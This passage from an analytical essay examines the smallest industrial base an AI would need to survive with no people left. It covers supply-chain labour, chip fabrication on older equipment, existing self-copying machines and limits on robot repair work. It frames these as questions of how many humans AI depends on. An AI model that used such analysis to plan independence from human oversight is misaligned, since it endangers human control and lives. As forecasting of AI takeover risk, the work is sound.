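Cotra could still be right, because she is asking a different question. Input-output analysis assigns AI a share of each worker's time. If 3% of a mill's steel goes to AI, the method counts 3% of the mill's workers, but the mill could not run if the other 97% died. A count of everyone whose loss might affect AI would have to include the whole workforce at every plant AI relies on.

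The size of the basic US industries gives a sense of how much this matters. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025:

| Industry | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Construction, except companies that build homes | 7.3 million |
| Freight by rail, water, truck and pipeline, and warehousing | 3.6 million |
| Metals and metal products | 1.8 million |
| Machinery | 1.1 million |
| Computers and electronics, including chips | 1.0 million |
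| Mining, oil and gas | 0.6 million |
| Chemicals, except medicines | 0.5 million |
| Electrical equipment | 0.4 million |
| Electric power | 0.4 million |
| Total | 16.8 million |

This is one country's set of basic industries at its present size, and it is incomplete because the country has no equivalent of ASML. The AI supply chain also relies on the same industries in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, China and Europe. Counting the whole workforces of all these industries would therefore give a total in the tens of millions.

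However, AI would not need every plant. It could get all its steel from a few mills and close the rest, which would bring the number of workers closer to AI's share. That share is a good estimate where one plant can serve the whole AI supply chain while running near full capacity. The larger count is a better estimate for power grids and rail networks, which need repair along their full length even when they carry little, and for any plant whose smallest workable size exceeds what AI needs.

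Cotra's guess therefore seems plausible for the number of people whose sudden deaths would disrupt AI today, but high for the number AI would need if someone had time to move its business to as few plants as possible. Neither number is the labor requirement of the minimum base, because both are based on today's machines and materials. Using fewer materials or simpler machines would change the entries in A, and nobody has worked out the table for such an economy.

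The AI supply chain draws a little from nearly every basic industry, which affects what kind of automation would help. Collier pointed out that companies have less reason to automate the many products far upstream of chips than to automate chip-making itself. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably do those jobs, so nobody would have to design a special machine for each one. If she is right, the number of industries involved matters less, but it becomes a serious obstacle if general-purpose robots turn out to be poor at many of these jobs.

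### Mapping the whole chain

Cotra would like to replace her guess with a detailed map of what people and robots each do at every stage of the supply chain. It would start with questions such as how automated TSMC and electricity production are now. It would also show how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs, and "how many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". Someone would then update the figures as automation spread. If her forecast is right, robots should take over more of the tasks within the next few years.

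Parts of such a map exist. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* plots 394 factories, mines, offices and other sites along the supply chain. For each stage it records the location, a description, the sources and how reliable those sources are, but its listed fields don't include the number of workers. Epoch AI has two related datasets. *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, and *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each major designer has sold and how much power those chips use. Neither dataset tracks the people who make and maintain the machines.

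Official statistics describe workers but don't trace AI's supply chain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) introduced categories for comparing occupations by their exposure to AI. Combining these with input-output tables would give a first version of Cotra's map for the United States, though AI can't necessarily do an exposed job alone. Nobody appears to have published a map that follows the whole supply chain and counts the workers at each stage.

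Such a map would need to measure output as well as count workers. The bureau expects employment in computing infrastructure to grow by 25% between 2025 and 2035 while output grows by 51%. It expects 13% more jobs and 33% more output in electric power, and 8% more jobs and 28% more output in semiconductors and other components. On these projections, the number of people who support AI could rise even as each unit of output needs about 15–17% fewer of them. The bureau says that it is generally conservative in allowing for new technology, so it may be underestimating how much robots will do.

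A falling headcount would not show that the remaining people were unnecessary, either. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a more direct measure, the share of a sector's output that would be lost if people stopped working in it. She calls a sector "adequate" once machines alone could produce anything, however slowly. She thinks the loss is still 100% in every major sector, so a chart of this measure would show no progress today, even where machines do most of the work. Applying the measure to each stage of the supply chain separately would be more informative, because some stages will probably run without people long before the whole chain can.

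## Whether making its own chips sets the minimum size

Designers of self-copying factories who planned to import anything usually planned to import chips. Borgue and Hein's probe would carry its chips from Earth, and Metzger's lunar industry would import them until its fifth generation. The main exception was the 1980 NASA team, which set aside 7 of its 100 tons for a chip plant. If a modern chip plant needs thousands of times as much equipment as that one, and an AI can't do without one, the chip plant may determine the minimum size of the base.

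### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

Chips are good things to import because they weigh so little compared with the machines that make them. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000, because a chip-making machine that weighs several tons contains only a few ounces of chips. Importing those chips avoids having to build the machines. Friedman thought this was why microelectronics was at "the top of everyone's list" of vitamin parts.

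The ratio doesn't show how fast the machine works. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine finishing one chip a minute would make its own weight in chips in 24 days. That seems far too short, because each chip would have to weigh an ounce for every ton of machine. Even a large AI chip weighs only about 1.4 grams before packaging, so a one-ton machine would need about 16 months.

A 100-ton factory might need only a few kilograms of chips, which even a slow chip plant could make in time. The difficulty is that the whole chip plant has to exist before it can make the first chip.

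### A 7-ton plant and a 150-ton machine

Freitas and Gilbreath cite a personal communication for the lunar chip plant's mass of 7 tons and power draw of "perhaps 20 kW". The team did check the materials, and found that the factory's 4 kilograms of boron would be enough for 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms of chips. This supports the chemistry, but it isn't evidence that 7 tons of equipment would be enough.

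A single modern machine can weigh more than 20 times as much. The newest extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which ASML calls High-NA, weigh 150 tons and cost about €350 million each, according to Yole Group's *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*. Ordinary EUV machines cost about €170 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a weight of 165 tons for an EUV machine at an Intel plant. Either machine would outweigh the entire lunar seed, and a chip plant also needs machines to etch, coat, clean and test the wafers.

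EUV machines are hard to build partly because they lose nearly all their light. Winston, of the newsletter Frontier, explains that the light bounces off about eleven mirrors on its way to the wafer, and each mirror reflects at most 70% of the light that hits it. At most about 2% (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. ASML counts 5,100 suppliers, nearly as many as Ford had for whole cars, and each of the hardest parts has only one qualified supplier.

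TSMC used 25.55 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to 3DTested's *TSMC reduces peak power consumption of EUV tools by 44 percent*. That is an average of 2.9 gigawatts, or 145,000 times the power of the lunar plant. Taipei Times (2025) reports that TSMC used 8.4% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023 and may use 23.7% by 2030.

The power comparison is unfair because TSMC's many plants make chips for most of the world, and a small base would need far fewer. But the base would still need at least one of each machine, and the machines are built for enormous output. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the scanner processes 175 wafers an hour. A wafer goes through the machine once for each layer that needs EUV. In 2019 TSMC planned 14 such layers for one generation of chips, up from five or six in the generation before, according to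 EUV Litho. At 14 passes each, the machine would finish about 12.5 wafers an hour. Each wafer has room for about 60 chips of the largest size a lithography machine can print, so the machine could print about 750 of these chips an hour.

NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of its latest GPUs, called Rubin, for a data center that draws 100 megawatts. TechSpot reports that each Rubin has two computing chips of about the largest printable size. If the GPUs last five years, the data center needs 8,000 new ones a year, which contain 16,000 computing chips. One EUV machine could print those chips in 21 hours, or in two days if half were defective, and would then be idle for the rest of the year.

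The factories that build EUV machines would have even less to do. ASML delivered 48 of them in 2025, enough for the whole world. A base with one machine might need a replacement only every decade or two, but it would have to keep the ability to make every mirror, laser and sensor in the machine. The argument for a huge base rests on this problem with specialists, and EUV machines are the strongest example of it.

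### Why imports only delay the problem

An industry that keeps growing can't import its chips forever. Metzger and colleagues found that even if a lunar industry imported only chips and made all its other electronics, launching the chips from Earth would become too expensive within a few decades.

Suppose a 100-ton industry contains 10 kilograms of chips and keeps doubling. It contains 5 tons of chips after nine doublings and 10 tons after ten. By then its owners have launched more mass in chips than they would have needed to launch for a 7-ton chip plant at the start, if such a plant is possible.

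Metzger's team therefore has the fourth generation of machines build lithography equipment, using control chips from Earth, so that the fifth can make its own chips. One laboratory could supply every site on the Moon, so the industry wouldn't have to build another laboratory each time it built another excavator. The team expects the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors per square millimeter than chips from Earth, but to be good enough for the machines there.

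An AI with no people left would have a stockpile instead of imports, and a growing industry would use it up quickly.

### Controllers and processors

A lunar factory needs chips mainly to control machines, which takes very little computing. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated the memory needed to control the system that would extract metals with acid, probably the most complex part of the chemical plant. It has 34 tanks, filters and other units, and at least 111 valves. They allowed about a thousand 16-bit words of memory for each valve and ten thousand for each unit, which comes to 0.9 megabytes in all. By scaling a figure from a starship study, the team estimated that the main computer would weigh 2.2 tons, but a modern computer that did the same work would fit in a pocket.

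An AI also has to make the processors it runs on. A single Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, 320,000 times as much memory as the team allowed for the acid plant. It has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A plant that made good valve controllers might be unable to make anything like it.

The least demanding plan would be for the AI to make only simple chips, for robots and machinery, and keep running on the GPUs it inherited. This would remove one cause of breakdowns, but the AI would lose computing power as its GPUs failed. The most demanding plan would be to reproduce everything that TSMC, ASML and the memory makers do. A middle plan would be for the AI to make its own processors on older and simpler equipment, and use more of them to do the same work. The same plant could then supply both the robots and the AI.

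### Running an AI on nine-year-old chips

NVIDIA's V100, announced in 2017, is a useful test of the middle plan. Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometers. The labels no longer match the size of any feature on the chip, but a smaller number means smaller and denser transistors. TSMC makes the Rubin on a 3-nanometer process. It made the V100 on a 12-nanometer process, before it began using EUV.

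Older lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) reports that the smallest feature these older machines could print was more than 30 nanometers across, compared with 13 for the first EUV machines. A chipmaker can print finer patterns on the older machines by printing a layer in several steps.

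According to NVIDIA (2019), a V100 can do up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 300 watts. The 100-megawatt Rubin site can do 160 billion billion a second. To match it, an AI would need

160 × 10¹⁸ / (125 × 10¹²) = 1.28 million V100s

and these would draw 384 megawatts by themselves. If servers, networking and cooling added half as much again, the site would draw 576 megawatts.

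The gap is wider for work that needs less precision. Rubin can do 700 billion billion 8-bit operations a second. The V100's matrix circuits would have to do the same work in 16 bits, so matching that speed would take 5.6 million V100s.

AIwire's *Nvidia’s Mammoth Volta GPU Aims High for AI, HPC* (2017) gives the V100 an area of 815 square millimeters. The table assumes each of Rubin's two computing chips measures 830 square millimeters, about the limit for lithography machines. It also assumes extra power comes from solar panels that weigh 10 kilograms per square meter and average 40 watts per square meter, allowing for night and clouds.

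| | Rubin | V100, matching 16-bit speed | V100, matching 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 40,000 | 1.28 million | 5.6 million |
| Area of computing chips | 66 m² | 1,040 m² | 4,560 m² |
| Power for the site | 100 MW | 576 MW | 2,520 MW |
| Extra solar panels | none | 119,000 tons | 605,000 tons |

The older chips therefore take 6 to 25 times as much power and 16 to 69 times as much silicon. Longer-term trends suggest a similar power penalty. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, or about 14 over nine years. Epoch AI's overview gives an improvement of about 40% a year but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Over nine years, those rates come to factors of about 21 and 10.

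Even 4,560 square meters of extra chips would weigh only about 8 tons, though making them would take more than that in raw silicon, chemicals and rejected wafers. The power supply would be much heavier, since the panels in the less demanding case would weigh as much as 700 EUV machines, not counting batteries and the extra servers.

### New designs for old equipment

An AI that used older equipment wouldn't have to copy older chip designs. Some of Rubin's advantage comes from better design, which an AI could reuse if it had the plans. The V100 shows how much design can matter. Forrest reports in *Nvidia Details Volta GV100 GPU, Tesla V100 Accelerator* that the chip's ordinary circuits did 15 trillion 32-bit operations a second, while the new matrix circuits on the same chip did 120 trillion less precise ones. The chip it replaced had the same 300-watt limit and was made with only a slightly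 older process, but it had no matrix circuits.

*Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, tries to separate the two effects. It estimates that moving the same circuit from a 12-nanometer to a 3-nanometer process cuts its area to 14% and its power to 43%. Moving back to 12 nanometers would multiply area by about 7 and power by 2.3. If the whole Rubin site scaled this way, it would draw 230 megawatts and have about 470 square meters of computing chips. The extra panels would weigh about 33,000 tons, roughly a quarter as much as in the less demanding V100 case.

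The loss in speed may be smaller than the loss in density. Chips running language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and denser processors don't shorten that wait. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 3-nanometer chip would run typical language models at most 2.9 times as fast as a 12-nanometer chip of about the same size. In its simulations, a specialized 12-nanometer chip slightly outperforms NVIDIA's 5-nanometer H100 overall on a set of standard AI tasks and uses at most about a third of the energy.

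These results are encouraging for a small base, but the study assumes that memory speed doesn't depend on the manufacturing process, and it gives its 12-nanometer chip the same kind of stacked high-bandwidth memory that new GPUs use. Epoch AI calls this memory the most expensive component of an AI chip, and three companies make most of it. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that one of them, SK hynix, has installed a High-NA lithography machine. An AI that made old processors but couldn't make good memory would lose more than a factor of 2.9. The simulated chip also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so a large model would have to run across many of them.

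The energy penalty for using much older chipmaking equipment may be fairly low. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021), a blog post, summarizes a paper on Google's AI chips that compared 45-nanometer and 7-nanometer processes. The newer process cut the energy used for multiplication by a factor of only 2.1 to 3.2, and for accessing memory on the chip by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The energy used to access separate memory chips fell by a factor of 6.3, thanks to high-bandwidth memory. An AI might therefore lose more energy efficiency by giving up modern memory than by giving up the smallest transistors.

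*AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, is much more pessimistic. It estimates that using older AI chips would raise overall costs at least tenfold, and argues that this makes cutting-edge AI virtually impossible without the latest chips. The estimate is consistent with the V100 example, but it applies to old chips with their original designs. CSET was also asking whether a country could compete, whereas an AI with no competitors might accept a tenfold increase in costs if it had enough power.

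### Fewer kinds of machine, more of each

Whether worse chips make the base smaller depends on how much computing the AI needs. The servers for the 10,000 robots in the earlier example would draw about 4 megawatts. If 12-nanometer chips needed 2.3 times as much power, the AI would need another 5 megawatts, which would take about 1,300 tons of solar panels. Those panels would weigh as much as eight EUV machines. The trade seems worthwhile, because the AI could then do without EUV machines and the factories that make their mirrors and light sources.

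For an AI population as large as today's, relying on older chips looks like a bad choice. At 30 gigawatts, the same power penalty would require another 39 gigawatts and almost 10 million tons of panels. An industry of that size could make full use of an EUV machine, and the power saved would soon outweigh the effort of building one. So a small base should probably start with older chips and develop better ones as it grows, much as Metzger's industry does.

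The energy saved by a simpler manufacturing process could offset only a small part of the extra power that its chips would need. SemiWiki reports that manufacturing the most advanced chips keeps getting more energy-intensive, but running AI chips still takes far more energy than making them. TSMC uses an average of 2.9 gigawatts, about a tenth of what the world's AI computing draws, and that includes the energy for making chips for phones and other products. Memory makers and suppliers use additional energy, but not enough to change the conclusion.

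With older chips, the base needs more panels, servers and wafers, but it mostly has to make these things already, and it can leave out a product with 5,100 suppliers. In designing the smallest closed industry, reducing the number of different processes is probably worth a large increase in tons.

Huawei developed AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain in China after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's processors made up about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. This suggests that an AI may not need every firm in the usual supply chain, but it is weak evidence of how small a chip industry can be, because Huawei can draw on one of the world's largest industrial economies.

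A 12-nanometer plant would still need extremely pure silicon, precise lenses, lasers, clean rooms, and many gases and chemicals, all of which the base would have to make. None of these studies estimates the combined weight of the smallest such plant and the equipment that supplies it. If the total were a few hundred tons, the solar panels for even 10,000 robots would outweigh it, and chips would not set the minimum size. If it were 100,000 tons, chips would probably determine the size of the whole base. The 1980 figure of 7 tons doesn't resolve this, because it describes a plant for control chips and has no published equipment list to support it.

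## What machines have copied so far

No one has built the lunar chip plant or any of the small factories designed to include one. But engineers have built robots that assemble copies of themselves within minutes, and printers that print many of their own parts. Whether these machines are evidence that a small industrial base could work depends mainly on what people gave them to start with.

### From a fuse to iron ore

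The robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse is worthless as evidence about industry, because a factory had already made almost all of the copy. Freitas and Gilbreath credit von Neumann with the point that a designer can make self-replication trivial by starting with complex enough parts. He thought it equally useless to account for the position of every atom. Even DNA describes an organism mostly at the level of molecules.

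Freitas and Merkle give other examples of trivial replicators. A falling domino produces another falling domino if someone has set up a row of them, and a letter replicates well in a room full of photocopiers. Freitas and Merkle contrast these with an ideal robot that the writer Douglas Hofstadter described. It would mine iron ore, smelt it, make nuts, bolts and sheet metal, and join these into larger and larger units until it had built a copy of itself.

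A machine needs two abilities to copy itself from ore. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes self-manufacturing, or making parts from raw materials, from self-assembly, or putting parts together. The machines built so far have mostly had one or the other.

### Finished modules

The most complex inputs are modules that are almost robots already. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) reported a robot made of such modules from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. According to Cornell University's *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), each module was a cube about 10 centimeters wide with a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication. The two halves of each cube could swivel, so a stack of cubes could bend over. A stack of four set its top cube on the table, then picked up more cubes from "feeding stations"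 and piled them on top of it. The stack could not reach over another as tall as itself, so the new robot helped by standing itself up. Copying took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

Nobody steered the robot, but people kept the feeding stations filled with finished cubes and the table supplied electricity. Lipson describes self-replication as a matter of degree, and he and a colleague point out that it depends on the surroundings. Rabbits, for example, replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and even worse in deep space. The robot's surroundings were unusually favorable because they provided both power and finished parts.

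Lipson's current group at Columbia University published a newer version in October 2026, in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each module has two motorized joints, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal". The parent robot moves around collecting scattered modules, which stick to it one by one. When it has enough, the new modules fold up into a second robot and the two bodies separate.

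This design needs no feeding stations, but a person chooses every step and turn and judges by eye whether each module has docked. A program controls only the separation. Zhang and colleagues report one success with each shape and have not tested whether a copy can make another copy. The inputs are about as complex as those used 21 years earlier.

### Treads, grippers and voxels

In 2001, Jackrit Suthakorn, a doctoral student of Chirikjian's at Johns Hopkins, built a LEGO robot that assembled a copy of itself from somewhat simpler inputs. According to Freitas and Merkle, a person drove the robot by remote control, and it built the copy from seven units, including two motors, two wheels and a gripper, while fixtures held the parts in line.

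A later version, from 2002–2003, needed no driver. It built each copy from four units: a controller, two treads, and a gripper with sensors. The robot followed painted lines to each unit, gripped it, carried it to the new controller, and pushed it into place. Freitas and Merkle report that a copy took 135 seconds. In a few of more than 20 trials, the robot gripped a unit slightly wrong because someone had placed it badly. Each copy switched itself on and could make further copies, so the design passed the "fertility test" that the 1980 NASA team had recommended.

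This is probably the best result for autonomy, but the robot makes only three joins, compared with one for the robot with the fuse. The new controller also came with its program installed. The speed is a poor guide to how fast a factory could copy itself because, as Freitas and Merkle point out, replication time depends on the number of parts and on how much the machine must make from disordered raw material. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) built a robot that assembled its copy from six simpler subsystems, a small step toward simple inputs.

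*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot and a building material designed to fit together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The basic block, or voxel, is an open cube 10 centimeters wide that weighs 65 grams. Its faces are circuit boards with magnets that hold neighboring blocks together and contacts that pass on power and data. Other units contain a battery and microcontroller, a motorized joint or a gripper. The robot crawls over a lattice of voxels like an inchworm. To build another robot, it anchors a control unit and a gripper to the lattice and works outward from them, because the magnets would hold down a copy built lying flat.

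The MIT team calculated how much faster construction would be if robots could build more robots. If one robot builds a solid cube of voxels, doubling the cube's side multiplies the time by 16, because there are eight times as many voxels and each travels about twice as far. If the number of robots doubles as well, the time rises eightfold. If the robots can also build bigger robots that carry many voxels at once, it rises only fourfold.

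These figures are based on a feeder that never runs out of voxels, and making a voxel takes soldering and epoxy. A central computer plans the robots' paths, and the bigger robots exist only as drawings. Robohub reports that Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the laboratory, thought a fully autonomous version was still years away.

### Single transistors

All the robots described so far received finished microcontrollers. *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* (Suthakorn and Chirikjian, 2006) describes machines that copy a control circuit from individual transistors, resistors and capacitors. Students in a 2003 course built three of them. In one, a reading head moves along the original circuit, where every component has a black-and-white code. Each code makes a feeder release the matching component, which slides down into its place in the copy. The machine needs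 no stored description of the circuit because it reads the original.

The inputs are simpler than in the other robots, but the machine copies less of itself. It does not reproduce the feeders, motors and reading head, which the students built in advance. Suthakorn and Chirikjian compare the circuit to deer, which reproduce without reproducing the forest they live in. That is reasonable for an experiment on circuits, but a self-sufficient industry would also have to reproduce the equipment the circuit depends on.

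### A printer that prints printer parts

RepRap is a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath invented it, and the project gives the designs away. The printer melts a plastic filament and lays it down in layers. Bowyer left assembly to people because they are much better with their hands than machines are. He expected them to do this work because the printer would also make things they wanted.

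The share of itself that RepRap makes depends on how it is measured. Jones and colleagues give 48% of the parts for each of the first two versions, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners are 73% of all the parts, so including them lowers the share to 13%. The second version weighs 7 kilograms, and its printed parts make up about a fifth of that (1.11 liters of plastic at about 1.25 kilograms per liter).

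At the printer's normal speed of 19 milliliters an hour, a full set of these parts takes about 58 hours to print. People then buy the motors, electronics, steel rods and other parts, and assemble the new printer. They adjust it until it is as accurate as the original, using calipers that the printer can't make.

The number of machines grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling about every three months. That matches the fastest replication time Ellery expects for his lunar factory. However, an unknown share of the 4,500 were printers that could make parts for a RepRap but few of their own parts, and companies sold many of these printers. The growth rate mainly reflects demand for cheap printers.

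### What is missing between filament and ore

RepRap starts from rawer material than the other machines do, but it is still far from making motors, bearings, sensors and chips from ore.

Bearings look like the easiest of these. Some users raised the second version's self-made share to 57% by replacing its rolling bearings with plain ones, though the designers had chosen rolling bearings to make the machine sturdier. The project's website, RepRap, later put the share at 70%. It says experiments have shown that the printer could make its own circuits, though not its chips.

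Motors are harder to copy. Brian Minnick set out to design an entirely 3D-printed 3D printer. The problems he lists include making a printable motor, and controlling the motors and storing the design without a microprocessor. Ellery considers printed motors the key to a self-replicating machine, but by 2020 his group had printed only parts of a motor. He also suggests storing the machine's data in magnetic core memory, an early kind of computer memory, and copying the data by magnetic induction.

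None of these machines makes a sensor or a chip. RepRap measures its nozzle temperature with a glass-bead sensor that its builder has to buy.

None of these machines starts from ore, either. RepRap comes closest, because someone with a small crop of starchy plants could make its plastic at home, although one step requires drying lactic acid until it contains less than one part water in 10 million. The metal parts still come from ordinary industry.

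Commercial factories in which robots build robots, like the one Fujitsu Fanuc planned, make products that can do far more useful work than a stack of cubes. But such a factory needs human supervisors, as well as metal and chips from elsewhere, and it doesn't build another robot factory.

| Machine | Inputs for one copy | What people did | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | finished cubes with motors and programs | supplied cubes and power | 2.5 minutes |
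| Columbia seal, 2026 | 5 finished modules | chose every step and turn | not given |
| LEGO robot, 2002–2003 | 4 finished units | placed the units, installed the program | 135 seconds |
| MIT robot, 2022 | voxels, joints, grippers, control units | made the units | not given |
| Circuit copiers, 2003 | transistors and other components | built all the machinery around the circuit | not given |
| RepRap, second version | plastic filament, plus bought motors, electronics and metal parts | assembled and adjusted it | about 58 hours of printing |

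Jones and colleagues wrote that no artificial machine had yet copied itself from raw materials without help. None of the later machines described here has done so either.

### Why nobody has built the whole thing

Freitas and Merkle's explanation is that large replicators would take 2 to 20 years to grow enough to repay investors, while venture capitalists usually want their money back within three to five.

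This explanation seems incomplete. Even the slow case, 20 doublings in 20 years, returns 100% a year before costs. If the investor discounts future income by 15% a year, a millionfold gain after 20 years is still worth about 64,000 times the investment. An impatient investor could sell after five years, when the factory was 32 times as large. The plan would lose money only if the factory's products sold for very little, or if wages, breakdowns and the risk of failure used up nearly all the growth. Apart from weak demand, these are largely technical problems, since better machines would break down less and need fewer operators.

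The materials for the second version of the RepRap printer cost about €350, including the motors and electronics. When parts are this cheap, someone who wants another printer has no economic reason to develop a machine that makes motors from ore, but an AI with no people left to buy from would have a very strong reason to develop one.

Lack of interest may also matter. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* blames a "giggle factor", meaning that a compact machine that makes itself sounds absurd to people used to factories much bigger and more complex than their products. The laboratory projects have been small. A doctoral student built the autonomous LEGO robot with help from a high school student, and a university class built the circuit copiers. No large, well-funded program has tried for decades and failed, which would have been strong evidence that full closure is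 extremely hard.

Low funding may explain why nobody has tried to build the whole chain, but the difficulty of making motors, sensors and chips probably explains why machines haven't copied those parts. Remote mines, ships and armies would probably buy a compact machine that turned ore or scrap into motors and bearings, even if it couldn't copy itself, yet no such machine seems to be on the market. RepRap, a printer designed to make as much of itself as possible, also made the same share of itself, 48%, in its first and second versions.

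## Whether robots and AI can take over the last human tasks

All the machines that have copied themselves so far relied on people. Participants in the Space Studies Institute's workshops on lunar factories, held from 1978 to 1980, expected repair to outlast the other human jobs. Freitas and Merkle quote their judgment that "the indispensable person in space will be the repairman", and that no machine could yet replace this person "in every eventuality."

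Repair is hard to automate because breakdowns vary. A production line repeats one task under conditions engineers can control, whereas a repairer has to find the fault, reach it, free a part that may have bent or rusted, and check that the machine works again. Even if robots could fix nine faults in ten, people would still have to fix the rest.

Today's robots also need people for many small jobs. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an evaluation for Epoch AI, gives several examples. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks thousands of kinds of item from warehouse shelves, but calls a person when it can't handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes without help once an employee has brought it to the right container. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for months, with remote operators taking over in many unusual cases. Each robot may need only a few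 minutes of help a day, but an AI with no people left would have to do without that help.

### How many humanoids there are and what they do

Humanoid robots matter most for these remaining jobs because the work is in places built for human bodies. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count for the first nine months passed 38,000.

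Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts global shipments at about 19,100 for the first half of the year. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao (2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments alone above 40,000. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid.

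Few of these robots do industrial work. In Counterpoint's count, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots in six months. By comparison, factories had five million industrial robots of all kinds in 2025, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). But Rivière and Denain note that most industrial robots follow fixed scripts, so they are of little use for handling unexpected faults.

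The humanoid robots that work in factories have narrow jobs. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot from the California company Figure spent ten months placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Salvador reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, and that BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage. In Chinese clothing factories, Aitu's robots load fabric into sewing machines. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Aitu's general manager says the robots perform single steps well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

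### Speed and errors

Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. They argue that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, but at those speeds it would do only as much as a person does in two to seven hours. To match an eight-hour human shift in 20 hours, a robot would need to work at least 40% as fast as a person.

Later reports are mixed on whether robots can match human speed. A BMW executive said in August 2026 that the humanoids the company was testing were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Tide News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) puts Aitu's robot at 20–30% of a worker's efficiency. But Xinhua describes a robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a person.

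Slow robots are a bigger problem for a company than for an AI with no human workers, which could use more of them. Errors are harder to tolerate, because somebody has to notice and correct them. Xinhua reports a trial in which a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, but a robot that failed on average once in 760 tasks would still have about a 5% chance of such a run. At the trial's pace, a robot working 7,000 hours a year would perform about 2 million tasks, and that failure rate would mean about 2,600 errors.

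### Tasks and places a robot has not seen

Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, using the best robot for each, humanoid or not.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | picking items of varying weight and fragility, underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | moving a person through a building, delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
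| Significant limits in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

The tasks most like repair have low grades. Connecting cables inside a PC resembles swapping parts between servers, which an AI would need to do to keep its inherited chips in use. No robot had attempted the full task. One had inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. In both cases, the ports were easy to reach. In the best furniture assembly demonstration, a person still drove all the screws. Tide News explains that screws are difficult partly because a robot has to line up the threads and cope with nuts that are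 slightly the wrong size.

Robots did much better at moving around than at handling objects. Rivière and Denain report that thousands of self-driving trucks already haul ore in remote mines with little human oversight. A truck can be ten centimeters off course without harm, while the same error would make a robot hand miss a bolt.

They identify transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining, as the main bottleneck. Figure tested this in September 2026 by having robots with its Helix 2.5 software tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 homes that were new to them. Salvador reports that the robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for the same software without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behavior. According to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole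 task without any safety intervention by a person.

This is good evidence that robots can use a skill in a new place, but weaker evidence that they can handle a new kind of job, because Figure had trained the robots on all three tasks elsewhere. A repair robot needs both abilities, and a success rate of 56% would leave almost half the jobs undone unless the robot could safely try again.

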